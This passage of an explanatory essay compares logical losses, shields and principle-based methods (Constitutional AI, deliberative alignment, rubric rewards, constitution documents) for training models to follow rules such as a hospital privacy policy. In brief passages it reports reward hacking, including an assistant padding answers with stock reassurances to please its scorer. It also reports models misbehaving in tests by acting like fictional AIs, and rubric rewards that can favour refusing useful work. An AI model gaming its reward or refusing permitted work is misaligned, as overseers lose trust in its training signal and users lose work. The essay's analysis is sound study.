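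After training, people can use the learned predicates to compute the truth of any formula on new messages, including formulas that weren't used in training. Badreddine and colleagues also describe a way to test whether a formula follows from the training formulas. It searches for parameter values that satisfy the training formulas to some threshold but leave the new formula below it. Finding such values shows that the training formulas don't guarantee the new one, but a failed search is inconclusive because gradient descent may have missed a counterexample.

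### Choosing an "if … then"

Logicians have proposed many arithmetical versions of "if a then b". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists more than half a dozen. The table below applies four of them to the message from the semantic loss example, with Name at a = 0.8 and "not External" at b = 0.4. The last two columns show how fast the rule's truth value changes as a rises and as b rises.

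| Version | Formula | Truth | Slope for Name | Slope for "not External" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.52 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b, at most 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes | larger of 1 − a and b | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Goguen | b/a, or 1 if a ≤ b | 0.5 | −0.625 | 1.25 |

Reichenbach gives the same 0.52 as the probability behind semantic loss, because both treat the two outputs as independent. The slopes matter more for training than the scores. Under Kleene-Dienes, training here only pushes the network to keep the message inside, as the hospital would want. But if Name were 0.5 instead of 0.8, training would only push the network to lower Name. Łukasiewicz and Goguen stop pushing too early. If Name and "not External" are both 0.8, both versions score the rule as completely true and have no slope left, although the network still gives sending the message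 outside a value of 0.2.

van Krieken and colleagues found that many of the standard operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for gradient descent. They also found a strong imbalance between the two sides of an implication. An ordinary message shows why this is a problem for the hospital. With Name at 0.1 and "not External" at 0.3, the Reichenbach slopes are −0.7 for Name and only 0.1 for "not External". Most messages contain no patient's name, so most of the training pressure would go into making the network less inclined to see names. To get the largest improvement over ordinary supervised training, van Krieken and colleagues had to combine operators in ways that no longer satisfy the usual laws of logic. If that holds generally, it weakens one of the attractions of the method, since the signal that trains best is not quite the formula that people wrote.

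Badreddine and colleagues avoid the imbalance with a guarded quantifier, which averages only over objects that meet a condition. Suppose one message has no name and two others do, and "not External" is 0.7 and 0.8 for those two. With an implication, the message without a name counts as perfect compliance, so the average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83. With a guard, the average is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. The guard also has no gradient, so training cannot improve the score by changing the network's output about whether a message contains a name. However, the guard needs a definite yes or no for each message from another source, such as a clerk's labels. A hospital with those labels for every message would already have solved much of its problem.

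In practice the choice of operators sometimes makes little difference. In *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026) sorted 200 documents from a German university's purchasing records into valid offers and other documents, such as invoices. An LTN that learned its predicates from the text had an F1 (a measure of correctness from 0 to 1) of 0.89 to 0.90 under all three fuzzy logics they tried. When a language model supplied the predicate values, the best version scored from 0.82 to 0.87 depending on the logic. Results varied by about 0.05 from one test split to another, so that gap is only weak evidence that the choice of logic matters.

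Haufe and Stolzenburg value the system mainly because auditors can check it. The system reports the value of each predicate, often with the passage that supports it, and the truth of six rules about valid offers. But the decision comes from a simpler formula, roughly "some typical sign of an offer, and no sign of something else". The program calculates the six rules separately and prints them beside the decision, so an auditor could easily mistake them for the reasons for it.

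### When equivalent formulas get different scores

In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A". But if A has a truth value of 0.8, the product rule gives "A and A" a truth value of 0.64, so repeating the clause makes the rule look less satisfied. Semantic loss treats equivalent formulas alike, so it gives both "A" and "A and A" a probability of 0.8.

Even a formula that is always true can affect training. When A has a truth value of 0.8, the product rules give "A or not A" a value of 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84. The slope with respect to A is 0.6, so adding the formula to the list would push A towards 1 for no logical reason.

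Logically equivalent versions of the hospital's rule also get different scores. With the product rules, "if it contains a name, it stays inside" scores 0.52, while "it contains no name, or it contains a name and stays inside" scores 0.456. Under Goguen, the original scores 0.5, but "if it goes outside, it contains no name" scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Two engineers could therefore encode the same policy correctly and train networks that behave differently. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, made such effects easier to study by defining a common language for formulas and treating each scheme as a different way to translate them into losses.

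### Rules about sequences and time

Many real rules concern the order of events, which the original LTNs handle awkwardly because they treat data as an unordered collection of objects. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) translate the rule "if a medical history review occurs, a physical examination must follow" for an LTN in a way that changes its meaning. Their formula joins the two parts with "and", so it is false for any patient who never had a review, even though the original rule doesn't require one.

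Two formalisations from 2026 make rules of this kind easier to write. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) adds variables that range over positions, such as steps in time or points in a network, and relations between positions, such as "next". A hospital could then write "if an email thread is confidential at one step, it is confidential at the next". The paper's running example uses videos in which a handwritten digit gradually appears, with the rule that a complete digit stays complete.

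In *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks*, Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2026) combine moments with longer events. They describe an event by four times that a network can learn: when it starts, when it is fully under way, when it starts to end and when it is over. In a football match, the interval for a pass opens with the kick, and the system then checks each frame in the interval to see whether a teammate gets the ball before an opponent does. Rinaldi and Serafini use tutorial examples and Mota and colleagues use synthetic ones, so both papers do more to extend what people can write as formulas than to show what networks can learn from those formulas.

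### DL2: measuring how far a formula is from true

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, measure how badly a formula fails instead of how true it is. Their loss is zero exactly when the formula holds, and it has no upper limit. It starts from comparisons between numbers:

- "t ≤ u" has a loss of t − u if t is larger than u, and 0 otherwise.
- "A and B" has the loss of A plus the loss of B, so it is zero only if both are.
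- "A or B" has the loss of A times the loss of B, so it is zero if either is.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that DL2 rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so it has no separate rule for "if A then B".

The hospital could write its rule as "if the probability of a name is at least 0.5, the probability of sending the message outside is at most 0.05". If the probability of a name is 0.8 and the probability of sending is 0.6, the loss is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.165. The slope is 0.55 for the name and 0.3 for sending, so for this message, lowering the probability of a name again reduces the loss faster than lowering the probability of sending. Repeating a clause still changes the loss, since "A and A" has twice the loss of "A". But equivalent formulas always reach zero loss at the same outputs, which fuzzy truth values do not ensure.

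DL2 also avoids some flat spots. If a formula requires two predicates to be true and both are at 0.2, the Łukasiewicz "and" gives 0 with no slope, so training cannot start. DL2's loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and its slope points towards the right answer.

Because DL2 works with any numbers the network computes, it can express rules that semantic loss cannot, such as a limit on how quickly outputs change as an image changes (a Lipschitz condition). It can also train on inputs outside the data. For a rule about every image close to a training image, it searches for a nearby image that breaks the rule, then adjusts the network on that image. This made training about ten times slower, while rules that refer only to training images made it about twice as slow.

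Fischer and colleagues measured how often the rule held (constraint accuracy) and how often the label was right (prediction accuracy) on CIFAR-100 and the image datasets used for semantic loss.

| Rule and images | Rule held (%), without → with DL2 | Label right (%), without → with DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images get similar outputs (MNIST) | 97.90 → 99.41 | 99.57 → 98.26 |
| A car looks more like a truck than a dog (CIFAR-10) | 93.67 → 99.68 | 91.69 → 91.91 |
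| Lipschitz, pairs of images from the data (Fashion-MNIST) | 5.62 → 99.78 | 92.66 → 89.08 |
| Lipschitz, any images near those pairs (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.00 → 98.64 | 92.79 → 81.10 |
| Blended images get blended outputs (Fashion-MNIST) | 21.24 → 53.16 | 88.58 → 87.77 |
| Nearly all or nearly none of the probability in each group, such as "people" (CIFAR-100) | 74.80 → 90.85 | 45.20 → 47.40 |

A final score of 99% is hard to interpret without the starting point. An ordinary network already satisfied the MNIST rule 97.90% of the time, and DL2 gained 1.5 points on the rule but lost 1.3 points of label accuracy. The Lipschitz result is much more impressive, since ordinary training almost never produced that property. The stricter version, which also covers nearby images, lowered prediction accuracy by nearly 12 points on Fashion-MNIST but barely changed it on MNIST. "Nearby" means within a small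 distance of images in the collection, so none of these figures shows how well the rules hold on images unlike those in the collection.

A formula can sometimes replace labels altogether. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict the distance from one point to every other point in a graph, using only a formula about how the distances of neighbouring points must relate. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct distances. But that formula determines the distances almost completely, and few rules about conduct determine an answer so fully.

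### The weight of the penalty

The weight on a logical loss determines the trade-off between following the rule and fitting the data, which is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that staff sent 30% of the messages containing a patient's name outside the hospital, and a network learns from these records. Let q be its probability of sending such a message outside. If the hospital adds semantic loss with weight w, the total is

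−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q) − w ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.3/(1 + w). With no penalty, the network copies the staff and breaks the rule 30% of the time. A weight of 1 halves that to 15%, a weight of 9 reduces it to 3%, and a weight of 99 to 0.3%. No finite weight brings it to zero as long as the records contain violations. Some of those violations may have been referral letters that needed the name, and the penalty suppresses them along with the rest.

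Giving the rules too much weight can make a network perform much worse. Rinaldi and Serafini write that studies of LTNs in image interpretation consistently found that logical knowledge improved performance. But De Santis and colleagues found that adding rules could hurt when they predicted the outcomes of cases from partial records of events. On records of sepsis patients, an LTN trained on labels alone had an F1 of 0.69. When they added rules to the same average as the labels, without weighting, the F1 fell to 0.19.

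They blame vacuous satisfaction, in which a network makes an "if … then" rule true by making the "if" part false. Another possible cause is conflict between rules and labels. One of their example rules requires the network to predict no complications for patients who received antibiotics within two hours of surgery, including patients who did have complications.

As a remedy, they first train the network for five passes through the data, with a weight of 0.8 on the labels and 0.2 on the rules. They then discard rules whose truth was low or varied widely between cases, and continue training with the rest. This raised the F1 to 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the same kind of network without any logic. The experiment changed the weighting and the set of rules together, so it does not show which change mattered more.

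In a second test, De Santis and colleagues added to the test set extra cases that followed the rules. For sepsis, 32% of the test cases then followed the rules, compared with only 4% of the training cases. The F1 was 0.90 when the network was trained with the rules and 0.73 without them. This is decent evidence that the network had learned the rules from few examples. But the rules agreed with the correct labels in the extra cases, which favours a network trained on the rules.

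### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A weight of 9 has no obvious meaning to a hospital administrator, whereas a limit of 3% does. Constrained optimisation lets developers choose the limit and leaves the weight to an algorithm. The task is to minimise the ordinary loss J while keeping the average violation C at or below a limit d. The standard method turns this into a single quantity,

J + λ(C − d),

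where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training and is never negative. After each adjustment to the network, the algorithm raises λ if C is above d and lowers it if C is below. In the hospital example, with C measured by semantic loss and d set to the value that corresponds to 3%, λ should settle at 9.

Developers have used this method in safety training for language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's comparisons of responses train a reward model. It trains a reward model R on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C on separate judgements of harmlessness. The language model then learns to maximise the average of R − λ(C − d). The argument for adjusting λ during training is that it responds quickly when the model becomes more harmful, while a fixed ratio risks overemphasising one goal. *Certifiable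 Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and adjusted λ using the average cost of each batch of responses.

The cost model in these systems is a learned estimate of harm, not a formula, and the limit applies only to its average output. Suppose the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.03. A model could stay within the limit while breaking the rule on every prompt of one kind, if that kind made up no more than 3% of the training prompts.

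Training may also fail to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the finished model satisfies its constraint, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. Such a guarantee still depends on later prompts resembling those used for the estimate and on the cost model measuring harm correctly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation, which avoids retraining but still does not ban harmful output.

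### Enforcing a formula

To rule out violations, developers have to put the formula somewhere other than the loss. The 2022 survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* distinguishes methods that add constraints to the loss from methods that build them into the network's structure. A hard output layer, like the one Bortolotti and colleagues tested, builds them in by removing the forbidden answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

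For the message with a 0.8 probability of a name and a 0.6 probability of going outside, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.48. The layer removes it and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.52. This gives 0.62 for "name, inside", 0.23 for "no name, outside" and 0.15 for "no name, inside". The probability of sending the message outside drops from 0.6 to 0.23, and the probability that it contains a name drops from 0.8 to 0.62, although the message itself has not changed.

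If the formula and the code are correct, such a layer guarantees that the network's answers satisfy the formula on every input, even unfamiliar ones, but the answers can still be false. If the network gives a probability of only 0.1 that a message contains a name when it plainly does, the layer leaves a 57% chance of sending the message outside, labelled as having no name. Exact rescaling also needs the same weighted model count as semantic loss, so it can take just as much computation. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hard constraints had no practical advantage over soft ones.

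The hospital's mail filter is a simple example of a shield, a separate program that checks each proposed action against a formal specification and then allows, changes or rejects it. Instead of blocking a message, a shield might replace the name with a record number or ask the model for another draft. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield can also operate during training, so that a system does no damage while it learns by trial and error. However, a model that trains behind a shield may never learn to follow the rule without one.

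A shield guarantees that no action forbidden by the specification gets through, provided that perception is correct, the environment behaves as the specification assumes, and every action passes through the shield. A filter on the mail server, for example, doesn't stop a file upload. Rules about a series of actions are harder to enforce because the shield has to account for what could happen several steps ahead, and Marra and colleagues warn that this can greatly increase the computation. When certainty isn't possible, they suggest weaker guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of failure or a guarantee limited to stated operating conditions.

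The hospital could use training and a shield together. If the trained model tries to send out 3% of the messages that contain names, and the shield's detector misses 2% of names, about 0.06% of those messages would get out if the two kinds of error are unrelated. They may well be related, because an unusual spelling that makes the model miss a name could make the detector miss it too.

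## Training on principles written in ordinary language

Logical losses and shields both need a formula whose predicates a network or program can compute. Developers who train on principles don't have to write one. They give a language model a sentence such as "protect patients' privacy when you send messages" and use the text or scores it produces as training data. The methods differ in which model receives the sentence and in how much of its content is trained into the final model's parameters.

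### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless chat assistant without human labels for harm. They hoped a short list of sentences could replace the tens of thousands of harm labels typically used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which were too many for anyone to read and summarise. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with many harmful requests.

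Suppose a clerk asks such a model to email a patient's landlord about her late rent, and the model's draft mentions her chemotherapy. The first stage of training would go as follows:

1. Draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to critique its draft accordingly, for example by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal.
2. Ask the model to rewrite the draft in the light of the critique.
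3. Repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
4. Delete the principles, critiques and first draft, and fine-tune a pretrained model to give the revised answers to the original request.

The fine-tuning data include the revisions but not the principle that shaped their wording. For example, the model learns from an email that asks the landlord for patience "for personal reasons", without being given the reason the email is so vague. Bai and colleagues revised answers to 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. People wrote about 42,500 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. To keep the model helpful, Bai and colleagues also trained it on ordinary answers to 135,296 other prompts.

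The exact text of the principles seems to have mattered little at this stage. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. Large models revised about as well without writing a critique first, and using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores. Many of the 16 principles were quite similar, so they probably encouraged harmlessness in general more than they taught separate rules.

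In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model with no further training, receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers as options A and B. The researchers take the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 become a label of 75% for A and 25% for B.

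A preference model then learns to give each answer a score s that reproduces these labels. In the usual design, the probability that A is better is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), so a 75% label for A pushes s_A − s_B towards ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. The assistant isn't given the principles in this stage either, and neither is the preference model. The preference model's scores reflect a blend of all 16 principles, so nobody can tell from a score which principle lowered it.

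Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, it assigned almost all the probability to one option, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They therefore had to limit the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a score difference of at most 0.4.

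Crowdworkers judged the 52-billion-parameter assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. It also rarely evaded sensitive questions. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the human labels used for the older models came from a period when workers often rewarded evasion. However, this difference also shows a practical advantage of principles, since developers can change the standard by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting new labels. The method still needed human labels for helpfulness. When Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long, it began adding stock reassurances to its answers, an early example of a model exploiting the system that scored it.

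### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with Constitutional AI has to infer the standard from examples and scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text itself. It is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI used it on its o-series models, starting with o1. The steps are:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
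2. Put the policy relevant to each request into the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and have the model reason about it and answer.
3. Filter the results with a judge that can read the policy.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that still sees the policy.

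For the landlord's email, the reasoning in step 2 might include "the policy lets me discuss a diagnosis only with people involved in the patient's care, and a landlord isn't". Constitutional AI also deletes the principle before fine-tuning, but here the reasoning that quotes or paraphrases it stays in the data. In step 4, the model has to produce that sentence without seeing the policy, which it can do reliably only if its weights store some of the policy's content. In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for something without the police tracing it. The model decodes the request, recalls a policy against helping people break the law, and refuses.

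OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and at answering harmless requests that look suspicious. This is good evidence that o1 was safer in these respects, but weaker evidence that the training method caused the improvement, because o1 was also more capable and could reason before answering.

The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* objects that a model judges its own kind of output during training, so any mistake in the starting model will spread and become entrenched. The objection seems correct but incomplete. If the model in step 2 takes "privacy" to cover diagnoses but not appointment times, step 4 trains that reading into the weights, and a judge with the same misunderstanding won't correct it in step 5. People can catch such errors by checking the finished model, but only if they think to test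 it on appointment times. The commentary also questions whether avoiding technical breaches of rules written in English would be enough to make much more capable models safe.

### Rubrics

A judge that reads a general policy has to decide for itself what matters in a particular answer. A rubric settles this in advance with a list of criteria, each with a weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

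R = [ Σ wₖgₖ (over criteria with wₖ > 0) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over criteria with wₖ < 0) ] / Σ |wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights, so the model earns credit for having the former and avoiding the latter.

Suppose the hospital's model has to write to an outside billing contractor about a wrong charge. The rubric's weights are 5 for explaining the error, 2 for including the invoice number, and −3 for identifying the patient. Their absolute values add up to 10.

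| Draft | Explains error | Invoice number | Identifies patient | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and private | 1 | 1 | 0 | (5 + 2 + 3)/10 = 1.0 |
| Complete, but names the patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | (5 + 2 + 0)/10 = 0.7 |
| Refuses to write anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0 + 0 + 3)/10 = 0.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The average of these three rewards is 0.67, so if they were the whole group, training would make the draft that names the patient slightly more probable, even though the rubric penalises it.

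Increasing the penalty lowers the reward for the complete draft that names the patient, but it raises the reward for the refusal, because the two always add up to 1 under this formula. If the hospital changes the −3 to −63, the leak gets only 0.1, but the refusal gets 0.9 for doing nothing. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which describes a method for models that work with images, uses a veto instead, though this is still a soft constraint. Only positive criteria earn credit, and a confirmed violation cancels all of it. The three drafts would then score 1, 0 and 0, so the refusal would be no better than the leak. A hospital would probably want something in between, and would have to design the reward to produce it.

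Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of prompts would be expensive. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so no weight had to be negative. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sampling 16 answers to each question.

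They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This worked best overall, though it makes it harder to trace a mark back to particular criteria. In one comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way with synthetic rubrics scored 35.9%. A model whose judge had a reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%, and one whose judge had neither scored 23.9%. Rubrics written by doctors (34.8%) did about as well as the synthetic ones, while synthetic rubrics written without reference answers did worse (32.0%). The information in a rubric seems to matter more than who writes it. In another experiment, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

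In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in both training and the final HealthBench test, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may reflect that model's biases. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that GPT-4o-mini's judgments differed from those of a panel of stronger models on about 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also found smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions, where such bias is less of a concern.

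*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check a criterion if the program can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, and uses a language model to judge the rest. A program could check the invoice number, for instance, but deciding whether a mention of "the retired judge in room 12" identifies a patient requires understanding the text. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) also combined yes-or-no judgements from a language model into a reward.

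### Documents about the principles

Fine-tuning on good answers, with or without reasoning, teaches by demonstration. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that demonstrations often don't determine what the model should learn, much as a training set of discharge letters could have taught the hospital's network the wrong rule.

Their remedy is to add a midtraining stage before the demonstrations. A language model writes many varied documents that discuss the developer's spec and the reasons behind it, and the model in training learns to predict their text, just as in pretraining. For the hospital, one document might be a nurse's account of why the assistant leaves names out of outside emails, including what happened when a patient's employer found out about an illness. The model learns from these documents how an assistant like itself should behave and why,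 and the demonstrations then teach it to behave that way. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues gave two copies of a model identical fine-tuning on preferences about cheese. One copy went on to favour affordable things in general and the other American things, depending on which reasons the earlier documents had given for the cheese preferences.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic makes such documents for its Claude models:

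1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
3. With the full constitution in its prompt, Claude writes several documents of each subtype, quoting the constitution where a real author would.
4. A new instance of Claude, also with the constitution in its prompt, reviews and rewrites each document.

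The instructions call for some documents that are neutral about the constitution or critical of it, and they forbid invented facts about the wider world. The largest collection contained more than 300 million tokens, including fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Many of these stories show an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations calmly. Stories can give a character's reasons as well as its actions, and some of these describe the AI's inner monologue.

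Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by turning each collection of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Training on the documents taught models the constitution's contents better than training on the conversations did. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining prepares models to learn facts from documents, while an assistant trained to recite unfamiliar facts in conversations may learn to make things up, but they say they don't fully understand the difference.

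Anthropic also still uses demonstrations. For one set, Claude invented users with difficult ethical problems and answered them while prompted to follow the constitution. It then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in view. The training data included the answers but not the instructions to follow the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests rose from about 1% to 19%. A principle's text can evidently matter a great deal when the data is being made, even if the text is left out of that data. This contrasts with the inaccurate critiques of 2022, perhaps because the newer model was better at applying a long text.

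Document training can teach a model the wording of its principles. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic later published it as the constitution. But a model can recite a text without acting on it, which Kutasov and colleagues list as a main risk of the method.

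### How the two companies use their documents

Anthropic now uses its constitution in most stages of training. The company writes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude uses the text to generate documents about it, relevant conversations, good responses, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings continue the approach of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used on Claude since 2023. Kutasov and colleagues report that the company has applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other training consistent with it. Kutasov and colleagues write that fully aligning a frontier model will still require, among other things, a way to ensure that rewards are consistent with the constitution. For example, training on coding tasks could reward a shortcut that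 the constitution would discourage.

OpenAI is less specific about how it uses its document in training. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI is training its models to align to the document's principles. OpenAI has since explained that no single method teaches them all, and that instruction-following, safety limits and personality often need different techniques. It mentions deliberative alignment as one technique that helps but is not a complete solution. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to reach within about three months.

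OpenAI also tests its models against the Model Spec. In a suite of tests released in March 2026, it found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o is because OpenAI tested older models against newer policies.

Anthropic writes its principles mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility, while OpenAI writes its own mainly for people, including its staff, users and policymakers.

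### Rules or explained values

The Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. It gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, in a system OpenAI calls the chain of command. The model must follow hard rules, mostly prohibitions, whatever anyone asks, but users and developers can change defaults, such as the tone of an answer. If a hospital built its email assistant on an OpenAI model and instructed it not to send patients' names outside the hospital, the model should refuse a clerk's request for an exception, because developers have more authority than users. The document also includes worked examples, usually with one response that complies and one that doesn't.

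Anthropic's constitution relies more on explained values and the model's judgement, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions. The reasoning, as Li and colleagues describe it, is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule does not cover. A hospital following this approach would explain that patients can lose jobs or stop confiding in doctors when their information gets out, and would expect the model to distinguish a referral letter from a note to a landlord.

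Anthropic had earlier tested an extreme version of this idea. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a 175-billion-parameter assistant with harm labels based on little more than "do what's best for humanity". Crowdworkers found it almost as harmless as a model trained with a detailed list of principles, and it was less likely to state a desire for power or survival. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues also considered it a serious drawback that such a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

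OpenAI makes much the same point in defence of rules. It argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, because the model would decide. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It also argues that specific guidance makes a model's behaviour more predictable, since a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. This is a strong argument for publishing rules that people can dispute, but it doesn't show that rules without explanations are the best training material. Li and colleagues tested this question on a short spec and found that adding either explanations or more detailed sub-rules worked better than the rules alone. OpenAI also expects that some important behaviour can never be reduced to explicit rules.

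### Where the words get their meaning

None of these methods differentiates the principle itself. Training on documents or good answers uses the usual loss for predicting the next token. Richardson and colleagues showed that this loss is also the semantic loss of a formula, but the formula is about which tokens come next, not about subjects such as patients or privacy.

In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward is

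∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)],

where y is a response, R(y) its reward and π(y) the probability that the model writes it. The reward appears on the right only as a multiplier. The algorithm needs to know how good a response is, but it does not need a slope for the judge or the rubric, so a plain yes or no from a judge is enough. With a logical loss, the slope runs through the formula to the network's own estimates, which is why the hospital's network could reduce its penalty by no longer recognising names. A judge reads the message itself, so a model that stops recognising a name gains nothing unless the judge misses it too.

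A predicate in a logic tensor network gets its meaning from the labels and formulas used in training, whereas the feedback model in Constitutional AI had already learned a usable meaning of "harmful" in pretraining. Bai and colleagues asked language models to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless response in each of 438 pairs. Larger models did better, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A model's understanding of a principle can therefore improve without any change to the principle.

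Anthropic describes Claude in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts learned from human text. But models also learn unwanted associations in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models misbehaved in some tests partly because they treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems in fiction often do. Even without such associations, a judge may interpret "privacy" differently from the hospital's policy, for example on referral letters.

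## Which rules can be written as formulas and which need sentences

Comparing formulas with principles is fair only if both can express the same rule. Some rules mean the same thing in either form, but for others, one form omits most of the rule's purpose, so an experiment would compare two different rules.

### Four rules

Suppose every message to the hospital's billing contractor must include an invoice number made of two letters and six digits. A short program can check this exactly, so the predicate doesn't need a neural network. A judge can also apply the rule written as a sentence, but might occasionally miscount the digits.

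"Pay every valid invoice eventually" needs a logic that covers sequences of events. Linear temporal logic has operators for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), and *TLA-Verus* (2026) combines them into a "leads to" pattern that fits this rule:

□(Valid(i) → ◇Paid(i)), for every invoice i.

*Trust by design* (2026) formalises a similar requirement, that a refund department must ultimately accept or reject each claim. Its formula ties each decision to the article and customer in the claim. Without such a link, paying one invoice would count as paying them all.

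The invoice formula is precise but hard to train on, because no finite record can show that it was violated. If the hospital hasn't paid an invoice after ten years, it might still pay in the eleventh. The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is near-best performance within a limit on experience that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy wanted. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that no algorithm can offer this guarantee for formulas that depend on an unlimited future. Formulas that can be settled in a fixed number of steps don't have this problem. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) recovers a guarantee for the harder formulas by letting the limit depend on one more parameter.

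A hospital would do better to require payment "within 30 days" than "eventually", because a late payment would then clearly break the rule. The rule also needs an end date, such as "for invoices received this year", so that a program can fully check it in a fixed number of steps. An AI judge would probably interpret "eventually" as a reasonable period, but it might allow 30 days for one invoice and 90 for another.

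The rule about patients' names gets harder to formalise if the hospital adds "except in an emergency":

(Name(m) ∧ ¬Emergency(m)) → ¬External(m),

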